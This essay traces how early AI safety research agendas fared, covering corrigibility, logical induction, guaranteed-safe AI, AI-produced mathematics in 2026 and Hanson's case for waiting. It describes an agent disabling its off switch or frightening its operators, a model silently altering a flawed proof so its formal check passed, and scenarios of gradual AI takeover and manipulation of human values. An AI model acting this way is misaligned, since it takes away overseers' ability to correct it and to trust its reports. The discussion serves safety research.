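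Prominent lists from 2025 show what became of these headings. Researchers from several countries wrote the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a conference in Singapore in April. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, issued a call for research called the Alignment Project. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, and Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

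| Early heading | Where it came from | What became of it by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and other theory of idealised agents | MIRI | Not a main heading for either company; the UK institute asks for other kinds of theory, such as complexity theory and game theory |
| Systems that accept correction | MIRI | MIRI's word for it, corrigibility, is still in use; most related work goes under control or oversight |
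| Verification, validity, security, control | Russell and colleagues | Close relatives of all four in the Singapore Consensus |
| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems* | A heading at Anthropic; "amplified oversight" at Google DeepMind |
| Reward hacking | *Concrete Problems* | Standard name for a common fault in trained models |
| Safe exploration, side effects | *Concrete Problems* | No longer main headings |

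The 2025 lists also include large entries that none of the three early agendas treated as a main problem. Examples are tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained network), and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

Some of the early headings lasted, but MIRI's lasted least well. The most durable describe a difficulty that almost any powerful trained system would raise. Those tied to a household robot or an idealised agent mostly faded, although Soares and Fallenstein had also tried to choose problems that didn't depend on a particular design. *Concrete Problems* had the advantage that machine learning researchers could start on it with the tools they already used, which fits Frickel and Gross's fourth proposition.

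Scalable oversight may still be on the field's agenda because it is a real problem that anyone would have noticed by 2025. If so, its early champions changed very little. The survival of a heading from an early agenda therefore doesn't prove that early choices last.

The record alone cannot settle this. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that every model in which success breeds success has a matching model in which inherent merit, or "talent", generates the same predictions about what happens over time, and vice versa. The urn, for example, can be matched by a coin whose chance of landing red is fixed before the first toss, at a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An observer who has seen k reds in r tosses should put the chance of red on the next toss at (k + 1)/(r + 2), just as with the urn. Any particular sequence of reds and blues therefore has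 the same probability with the coin as with the urn.

The difference between the urn and the coin matters to anyone who wants to steer a field, though, because an extra red ball at the start changes the odds of every later draw from the urn, while shouting "red" before the first toss has no effect on the coin. To tell which one a field resembles, someone has to intervene or find an accident that had the effect of an intervention, such as the deaths that Azoulay and his co-authors studied. AI safety has had no comparable event that would show what the 2025 lists would look like if *Concrete Problems* had never appeared.

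The comparison is harder still because some of the people who wrote the early agendas were also involved in the later ones. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and a heading they helped write in 2016 reappears in a list from the company. Russell and Tegmark were among those who led work on the Singapore Consensus. The later agendas are therefore not independent judgements about which problems matter. Path dependence would produce this pattern, with people carrying their questions into positions of influence. The pattern would look the same if people with good judgement had picked good problems and then risen because of that judgement.

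### The predictions of 2015

In the essay MIRI published in 2015, Soares made forecasts that can now be checked. The easiest to check is his guess that big funders would probably arrive within five years. They did, and MIRI was among those that benefited. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists much larger grants to MIRI from Open Philanthropy after a first grant of $500,000, including $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, plus a surge of cryptocurrency donations in 2017. The 2017 grant was about three times MIRI's revenue for 2014.

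Soares was less accurate about where the money would come from. He mentioned the National Science Foundation, but its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with Open Philanthropy as a partner, opened only in 2023. He also thought the field might be "funding-saturated in a few years' time", which is partly true at best. Dickens says technical research is considerably better funded than policy work, but acknowledges that some technical areas may be short of money. The summary of his report gives rough estimates in which spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than a tenth of spending on research.

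Soares correctly predicted that money would be easier to find later, which supports his first reason for giving early. That isn't evidence for his second reason, that the field would be harder to shape later.

His fear that short-term projects such as driverless cars would crowd out long-term risks looks mostly mistaken, because long-term risk became a mainstream subject. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) notes that claims of an existential risk from AI regularly appear in the news and have led policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to the AI safety community for solutions. Much research also addresses the present-day harms of AI, but the people who do it mostly belong to a separate community, often called AI ethics, which has frequently been in open conflict with AI safety.

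Dickens's complaint is almost the opposite of Soares's. He thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts give a 25–75% chance of it arriving within 5 to 10 years. Soares was wrong partly because his categories merged. The language models that companies sell today are also the closest existing systems to the ones he worried about, so a study of how they deceive users can serve both purposes.

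Whether MIRI shaped the field is harder to judge. Its technical agenda had little success, judged by the 2025 lists. But Ahmed and her co-authors identify web forums and career advice as one of four core sites where the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas, alongside forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, one of the most important of these forums, in the late 2000s. Their paper describes a typical path in which a student joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and ends up building language models at a company. If that path is common, MIRI had a large influence on who joined the field and what they worried about, but much less on the work they went on to do. Most of this influence also dates from before 2015, so it didn't come from the money Soares was asking for.

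MIRI also gave up some of its chances to influence the field. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private unless it had a reason to publish, because it feared the results might help people build dangerous systems. Other researchers could not take up the work that MIRI kept private. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the newer line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

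Then MIRI turned from solving the technical problem to warning the public about it. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which explained why he expected catastrophe. In 2023 he campaigned for a halt to advanced AI development, and Soares moved from executive director to president. MIRI set up a technical governance research team in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

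This counts against the premise that early choices last. MIRI had more reason than any other group to stick with its agenda, yet within about nine years of announcing the agenda it had moved its main effort elsewhere. A donor who gave in 2015 to establish a research programme ended up with a small body of mathematics and a well-known advocacy group. The donor may still have been right to give, since MIRI could draw attention in 2023 partly because its people had been writing about the danger for more than twenty years. But that reputation is one of the general-purpose resources Ord recommended building early, not a lasting research agenda.

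### What a new paradigm changes

The main objection to the idea that early agendas last is that AI keeps changing. The three agendas predate large language models of the present kind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* places the breakthroughs that led to GPT in OpenAI's 2018 work. When the technology changes this much, old expertise loses value and young researchers have a reason to start afresh. In terms of Arthur's model, the lead goes back to zero. There may then be a special window after every big change in AI, and the one in 2015 may have been only the first of several.

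A version of Pólya's urn illustrates this objection. The urn contains one black ball, and whenever someone draws it, they add a ball of a new colour. Once the urn holds 102 coloured balls, the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is only 1 in 103. But if the black ball becomes more likely to be drawn every time a new colour does well, new colours keep arriving and any early lead can be lost. AI over the past decade has looked more like the second case.

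Defenders of the premise can reply that a field consists of people, words and money, which carry over when the technology changes. In 2017, for example, Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training a system from human judgements about which of two short clips shows better behaviour. They tried it on video games and simulated robots. Within a few years, the same basic method had become a standard part of how companies turn language models into chat assistants.

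Events in 2022 also give some support to the case for continuity. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to AI safety and related causes that year, then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt in November. This was an outside shock, a bit like the death of a star scientist. Ahmed and colleagues report that the community remained strong afterwards. They think its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members now spread across industry, universities and policy organisations keep its ideas in circulation.

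They base this on a close description of the community, without a comparison group, so they cannot show how much would have changed with a different beginning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits the same culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking, but it relies on their account for its description of the culture, so it adds little evidence.

On balance, early agendas seem to have had a lasting influence on who works in the field, who funds it and what they worry about, but much less on particular research programmes. Someone who joined in 2015 because of MIRI may well still be in the field, worried about the same outcome and using some of the same words. But she is probably doing experiments on language models, which was on nobody's agenda in 2015. So although there seems to have been an early window for influencing who joined and what they feared, the field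 has had at least one more chance since then to choose its problems.

### Who sets the agenda now

In 2015 a few small nonprofits could publish a list of problems and hope that others would take it up. Today what a newcomer works on depends more on who will fund it and who controls the models. Dickens says that AI companies invest a significant amount in safety research. He also mentions recent calls for proposals from the UK government's AI Security Institute, two private funders (Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute), and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

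The companies also control access to the leading models, which gives them a large say in which experiments outsiders can do. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the few graphics processors needed to train a language model. Leading models now cost far more. Azoulay and his co-authors would expect insiders to keep control of research that depends on such models.

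Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how much each group spends. Dickens identified 77 organisations, but his list covers only policy, advocacy and work on AI and animal welfare. AI Impacts, using a different definition, found just over 50 in the whole field in 2016. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure how work is split between research and policy, and that his view of the balance is an impression. He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

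The concentration of money and computing power also weakens the argument from the urn model. In that model, newcomers copy a random member of the field, so any one member's influence over them shrinks as the field grows. If newcomers instead study whatever a few grantmakers and research directors will support, persuading one of those people can redirect dozens of researchers at once, however large the field is. Critch complained of this in 2015, saying that academics fit their plans to the wording of the grant. Late changes of direction are therefore easier than the urn model suggests, though mainly for people whom the funders and companies already listen to.

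## The case for building mathematical tools early

Early work can be worth doing even if it doesn't change a field's direction, as long as someone can use the results later. Theory is most likely to be useful later if it holds no matter how engineers end up building AI. MIRI bet on this kind of theory in the mid-2010s, and two pieces of that work are now old enough to judge.

### Why MIRI began with theory

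In a Q&A on the EA Forum on 11 June 2015, ten days after Soares became MIRI's executive director, a reader asked him which parts of the agenda depended on things that nobody yet had any idea how to do. He answered that these were the agenda's own subject headings, such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. A faster computer won't help if nobody can say what a well-designed system should compute.

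MIRI used toy models to look for the missing ideas. These typically assumed that an agent has lots of computing power and plenty of time between actions, knows every action open to it, and maximises a given utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). Soares admitted that the models captured only a small part of the real problem. But if researchers can't solve a problem even under such favourable conditions, they know they lack a concept.

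Soares also wanted to start early because he thought academics are much better at exploring a formal problem than at turning a vague worry into one. A few people therefore have to do that slow first step before many others can help. His precedents were Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computing, Claude Shannon, who laid those of information theory, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who laid those of probability. Critics said that work on distant AI gets no feedback. Soares replied that Kolmogorov got plenty, because he could check whether a definition captured the properties he wanted.

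### The off switch

An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if its operators switch it off first, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 5. If it loses 1 point by disabling the switch but is then sure to finish, its expected score is 9, so it will prefer to disable the switch even if it neither fears death nor dislikes its operators.

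MIRI used the word "corrigible" for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. One obvious way to get there is to award points for shutting down. But if shutdown earns 12 points, the system does better by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. An award of exactly 10 removes both motives. In general, the designer adds a correction θ to the shutdown score,

θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

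where U_N is the score for the ordinary task, U_S is the score for shutting down, and E is the expected value. In the example, the system now gets 10 points if it leaves the switch alone, whether or not anyone presses it, and only 9 if it disables it.

This makes the system indifferent to the switch, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. If maintaining the switch's wiring lowers its score by 0.1 points, the system expects 9.9 points with upkeep and 10 without, so it lets the wiring rot. It also has no reason to give an off switch to any second system it builds to help with the task. *Corrigibility* (2015), which Soares wrote with Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, examined several proposals of this sort and found that none met every requirement.

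MIRI had stated the problem precisely but had not solved it, and others took it up. In a second question session on the EA Forum, MIRI (2016) pointed to interest from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and to joint work by the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind. The Berkeley group's approach was to make the system unsure what its owner wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the owner, who knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, while letting the owner veto a bad action is worth 5, so the system has an incentive to keep the off switch working. That incentive disappears if the system becomes certain what the owner wants, and weakens if the owner makes mistakes.

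None of this arithmetic applies directly to today's commercial language models. They have no written utility function to which an engineer could add θ. Developers try to get similar behaviour through training instead.

### Betting on unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the axioms also knows all their consequences, so it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however hard the proof. This is no use to a reasoner with limited time, such as a computer that has to bet on whether a very distant digit of π is a 7.

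Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs that run in a reasonable time. The market must set prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

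Suppose the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for one distant digit after another. A simple program that sells one share in each of 1,000 such statements collects $200. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, it eventually pays out about $100. The program could repeat this forever, so a market that meets the requirement has to lower its price to about 10 cents, the sensible probability, long before anyone can compute the digits.

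Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a single algorithm can meet the requirement against all such traders at once. They also showed that its probabilities converge over time, become consistent with one another and reflect patterns in statements that nobody has proved yet. In his 2015 session, Soares had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. A little over a year later, he counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three.

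Outsiders disagreed about the value of the logical induction paper. MIRI reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it important and theoretically interesting, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it. Open Philanthropy's research advisers also doubted that logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety at all. One of its technical advisers was Paul Christiano, and Soares traced an important part of their disagreement to how hard it is to align a system without a principled theory of how it reasons. If lacking such a theory doesn't make alignment much harder, logical induction is good mathematics but isn't necessary for safety.

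So far, the evidence supports the doubters. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it has mainly influenced other theorists. In 2023, for instance, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on it in a theory of how agents with limited computing power should make decisions. The language models that now write mathematical proofs were developed through ordinary machine learning and, as far as outsiders can tell, without logical induction. A theory of reasoning could still become useful for checking such models, but ten years is a long time to wait for a first application if advanced AI is close.

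### Theory before machines

Hanson objects forcefully that theorists who work before anyone has a concrete design will probably make the wrong assumptions. MIRI's toy models are a fair example. They assume that an agent is given a utility function and has plenty of computing power, but nobody gives a language model a utility function, and computing power is among the scarcest resources in the industry. Some people at MIRI had moved part of the way towards this view by 2016, when the organisation began to split its research time between its 2014 agenda and a new one on machine learning, led by Jessica Taylor. Taylor said she would find it hard to think about alignment without thinking about how feedback might train a system to do good things.

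Turing's work is the closest of Soares's precedents to what MIRI hoped for, because his theory came before the machines. In 1936 Turing wanted to settle a question in logic, which was whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any mathematical statement, if it is provable. To answer it he had to define a mechanical procedure, so he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other, given a description of it on the tape. He also proved that no such machine could decide provability for every statement. Twelve years later, on 21 June 1948, engineers in Manchester ran the first program held in a computer's electronic memory.

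It is less clear how much they owed to Turing. American engineers had finished ENIAC, a huge electronic calculator programmed with switches and cables, in 1945 without needing his paper. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the stored-program design doesn't cite it. But von Neumann knew Turing's work, a colleague later remembered him recommending the paper during the war, and Turing designed a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory at the end of 1945. I suspect that computers would have arrived at about the same time without the paper. But the paper also proved that some questions are beyond any computer, which engineers could not have proved by building machines. That proof applies to today's computers as well as to Manchester's.

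This supports theory that doesn't depend on a system's design, but the precedent has limits. Turing started from a precise question that logicians already cared about, whereas MIRI had to guess what the builders of some future system would need. Soares's list also contains only successes, and nobody keeps a list of the formal theories developed for machines that were never built or that took a different form. Knowing what no computer can do also hasn't made ordinary software safe.

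### Guarantees about a model of the world

The best-known current version of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author was the mathematician and programmer David Dalrymple. It proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, each made up of three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines what must or must not happen there. A verifier provides a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model.

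For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, lines, demand and weather. It could leave out most of the rest of the world, because the framework requires it to include only effects that bear on the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, they should if possible allow for more outcomes than will really occur. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier might then show that the chance of leaving this range in a given year is below one in a million.

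That figure is only as good as the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, all anyone can say about the real grid is that

P(failure) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%,

so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the part that nobody proved. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change the total. A model can also predict well in general and still go wrong where it matters. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, since errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn two things together, a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse.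 It cites work in which researchers measured the gap between the two. This is encouraging, but it is still a proposal.

A verifier can't determine which properties an aligned system should have, and MIRI anticipated this difficulty in 2016. Replying to a reader's joking question about proving AI systems friendly, it said that the main challenges lay in design rather than verification, because nobody yet knew what those properties were.

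The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body independent of the government, put £59 million into the approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aims to protect critical infrastructure, including energy networks. But in January 2026 Dalrymple told *The Guardian* that the time to prepare for the risks of advanced AI was running out. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports his forecasts that AI systems would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, and that within five years machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. He said complete guarantees might not arrive in time, so the most realistic course was technical work to control the systems and limit the damage.

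This is a significant concession from the person in charge of a guarantee programme. It fits Ord's reasoning that projects with many dependent stages lose most of their value when deadlines are short. The programme could still have been worth starting, since partial guarantees for narrow systems such as grid controllers could be useful well before anyone can give one for a general AI. But producing the proof, one of the laborious parts of a guarantee, was about to become much easier.

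### What has anyone checked?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

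Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, put the share at about a third. Either way, most of the results appeared without a formal proof, so people have to judge them by reading them.

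OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) noted. Another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues considered normal at the frontier of mathematics. An outside group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to publish but, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not endorse the findings.

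In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the most prominent families for reusable ideas. None had passed peer review, and OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs marked their review status as "unchecked". Nineteen were labelled as having a Lean proof of the main result, but Xie did not run any of the code. Seven weeks after the release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable. He thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried most about those without Lean verification.

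One of the best-supported results is a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library. Leech and colleagues report that somebody outside OpenAI has replicated the formal check, and they see little room for rigging. A mathematician can therefore read the nine lines to see what is claimed and rely on a computer to check the proof.

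### Proving the wrong thing

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched their intended meanings across the release as a whole. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection about two-dimensional complexes, which are shapes built by gluing triangles together. The formal version omits the condition that the complexes be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

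People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated the main statements of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. The team then used AI models to search for errors and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the original theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

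A mismatch between a formal definition and its intended meaning can make a theorem trivial. One project that Qiu and colleagues studied included a theorem about sums of random steps, each of which had to average zero given everything known beforehand. A mistake in a definition also required each step to be known beforehand. Only steps that are always zero meet both conditions, so the theorem didn't apply to random fluctuations, even though the computer had accepted a valid proof of it. The project's developers later corrected the definition.

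The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof's claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, is true, but the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned Lean code that passed the check. A reader who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

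They found something similar in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper claims to control a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem can be correct even if the paper's explanation of it remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate ordinary mathematical writing faithfully in every case. Like Turing's theorem, this result rules out a general method but not success in individual cases, such as a particular paper.

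A dispute over another result, on Yang–Mills theory, is almost entirely about the statement. The theory underlies most of particle physics, and there is a million-dollar prize for showing that it is mathematically sound and has a property called a mass gap. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part, known as existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and said it did, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the prize problem, called the result a very important milestone.

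The physicist Peter Woit disagreed. He pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other methods establish further properties, and he argued that OpenAI had produced this kind. When the committee released more material, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. If Woit is right, a million lines of correct code prove something other than what the prize requires, and further checking of the code would not reveal this.

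Mathematicians have a written problem to compare the code with, but a safety guarantee has to match what people want from a machine, and nobody has written that down. "Keep the grid's voltage below this limit" looks like a reasonable specification, but a system could meet it by cutting off everyone's power.

### Does cheap proof favour starting early?

The time needed to produce formal proofs is falling quickly. In September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that by 9 November the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. The AI startup Axiom Math also announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. It said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

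This weakens the case for proving things early. One of Ord's reasons to wait was that later tools would make the work easier, and for proofs they clearly have. The argument from serial depth is also weaker, because if a machine can prove a chain of ten lemmas in a week, nobody needs to start decades ahead. A MIRI researcher who spent a year on a difficult proof in 2015 could have left it for 2026, if the theorem was precise enough to write down.

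Suppose a research project spends 20% of its time finding the right definitions and 80% on proofs. If proofs become 8.8 times faster, the project takes 20 + 80/8.8 ≈ 29% as long as before, and definitions take up 69% of that time. Even if proofs took no time, the project would be only five times faster. So if the field has to start early on anything, it should start on the definitions.

Both of MIRI's products look better viewed this way. The obstacle in corrigibility was that nobody could state a requirement that rules out both resisting the off switch and letting it decay, not that nobody could find a clever proof. Much of the achievement in logical induction was finding a single condition that implies so many sensible properties. But these may not have been the right definitions to look for, and the objection that early theorists guess wrong applies fully to definitions.

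AI models are also getting better at checking whether a formal statement matches the informal one. They caught the 11 mistakes in the hand-made statements from the *Annals* after human reviewers had missed them. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 pairs of informal and formal statements, and the best model correctly judged whether the two matched in 82.7% of cases. Always answering "no match" would have scored 56%. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of the answer key, and a person reviewed only the cases where its answer was uncertain, so the score partly measures how much AI models agree with each other. An error rate of one in six would also be far too high for a safety specification. At a meeting of mathematicians in London in October, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

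It is also unclear how much the new mathematics will help build safe systems. None of the 38 families that Xie describes is about AI. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

Automated proof helps theorists find out faster that a definition is bad. Someone who proposes a formal definition of corrigibility can now ask a machine to prove that some absurd system satisfies it, such as one that obeys its off switch but lets the switch's wiring decay. In 2015 people had to find such flaws by hand. Work on definitions is more productive in 2026 than it was then, and it will probably be even more productive in 2028. A theorist who expects advanced AI in the 2040s could reasonably wait for better tools, but one who shares Dalrymple's view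 of how much time is left has to work with the current ones.

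## The case for waiting

Better tools are one reason to put off a difficult proof. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that similar reasons apply to nearly all work on AI risk. He debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog they once shared, and has restated his position several times since, in a post of 2017, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He accepts that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will then deserve a lot of effort. But he wants people to hold back most of that effort until they know what they are dealing with. His case has five premises:

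1. People will know more about the problem later.
2. Resources that people save now will grow.
3. Problems will show themselves in concrete systems before it is too late.
4. Solving a problem takes resources more than it takes years.
5. Only "foom" would break this pattern.

Foom is a nickname for rapid, local growth in capability that makes one AI system more powerful than the rest of the world put together.

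### Building a field in the year 1000

Ord also made the first point, which he called nearsightedness, but Hanson illustrates it more harshly. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could not have done anything useful, and founding a field to study these problems would have been silly. He thinks the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until somebody needs it, and he told his interviewers that being off by a factor of ten would be crazy.

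On that test, the result for AI safety depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. The field took about ten years to grow from a dozen full-time people to about 1,100. Someone who started in 2015 and expected human-level AI in 2040, the median in the survey Ord used, was starting 25 years ahead, two and a half times as early as that growth required. Hanson thought AI was at least a century away and perhaps several centuries, which would make the same start at least ten times as early as required.

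Hanson got his estimate by asking experienced researchers how far their own specialties had come in the past 20 years. If a specialty has covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in that time, it needs another 180 years at the same pace. Hanson trusts such answers more than forecasts about AI in general, because people who think about a distant subject in the abstract tend to forget the details. But he admitted that the method fails if the pace changes, and it would hardly have predicted a model that produces hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in 2026. He could reply that every AI boom since the 1960s has had astonishing demonstrations, and that a machine can excel at one kind of task while being far from able to do the rest, but this reply gets weaker as machines excel at more kinds of tasks.

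Hanson accepted that a few people should work on the problem now, because somebody has to judge whether the time has come and needs to understand the subject well enough to tell. He thought ten or a dozen people might be enough and a hundred probably would be, perhaps with an extra justification if their work also advanced something like decision theory. The whole field was about that size in 2015, so he objects to its growth, not its existence. The few people he would keep on the problem will presumably also write the first lists of research problems, so his advice still allows a small group to shape the agenda early.

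He worried more about the tens of thousands of others who talk about AI risk and, he thinks, crowd out discussion of other futures. He also feared that too many early alarms would make people ignore a later one, as he thinks happened with space colonisation enthusiasts. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that humanity's actions over the next year will have great consequences. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had recently said that Congress has "maybe a year" left. If that year passes quietly, the next warning will be harder to believe, even if both men were right to worry.

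### Danger without foom

Hanson's exception for foom comes from his views on how unevenly technology advances. If AI is on average two centuries away but could arrive all at once in any year, the chance of its arriving next year is about 1 in 200, which he agrees is high enough to justify some work now. If it instead arrives through thousands of small improvements, it will take about two centuries, give or take 10%, and nobody needs to hurry.

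He thinks the record suggests that progress comes mostly from small improvements. A few papers in every academic field get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small share of the total. The speed of the best locomotive also rose fairly smoothly through the 19th century. He expected AI firms to stay close enough to one another to keep each other in check, as armies and employers do. He has done well on this so far. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that rivals can match the most capable systems within months.

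Wei Dai, a programmer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied to Hanson's 2017 post with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. The four reasons are disjunctive in that any one of them could be enough to justify urgency, and none of them requires foom.

Dai doubts that property rights will hold up once AI systems are far more capable than people, whether there is one such system or millions. If Dai is right, people can't count on living comfortably off their investments while machines run the economy.

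Dai also thinks that alignment is an extra constraint on a system's design, and that it probably makes the system more expensive to build and run. If the first human-level systems are unaligned, aligned ones may never be cheap enough to displace them.

Even a gradual takeover of the economy could be quick by human standards. If AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's doubles each year, they will control more than half in under seven years.

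Finally, superintelligent systems may arrive soon after people discover how hard alignment is. These systems could use propaganda, cults or clever philosophical arguments to change what people want. Dai wrote that a person without an equally capable, aligned AI to protect them might keep their property but be unable to secure their own mind.

Together these reasons make a good case that AI could go badly without foom, but a weaker one for working on the problem in 2017. Hanson similarly thought that an argument by Paul Christiano might explain why the consequences would be bad but not why anyone had to act so early. One commenter on Dai's post noted that even if things change fast, waiting makes sense as long as the warning comes soon enough and people can move resources quickly. Dai's second and third reasons count against this, because competition and growth could use up the time between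 the warning and the loss of control.

A warning might last about a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of Hanson's later posts, quotes him as expecting the world economy to go through a transition of roughly that length at some point in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. After that, the economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Dai also considered a clear ten-year warning, but thought it would be "pretty hopeless" to begin work only then. The safest approaches to alignment seem to Dai to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which could take a century or more even if people start now. Hanson and Dai therefore disagree mainly about what people could do in the time a warning gives them.

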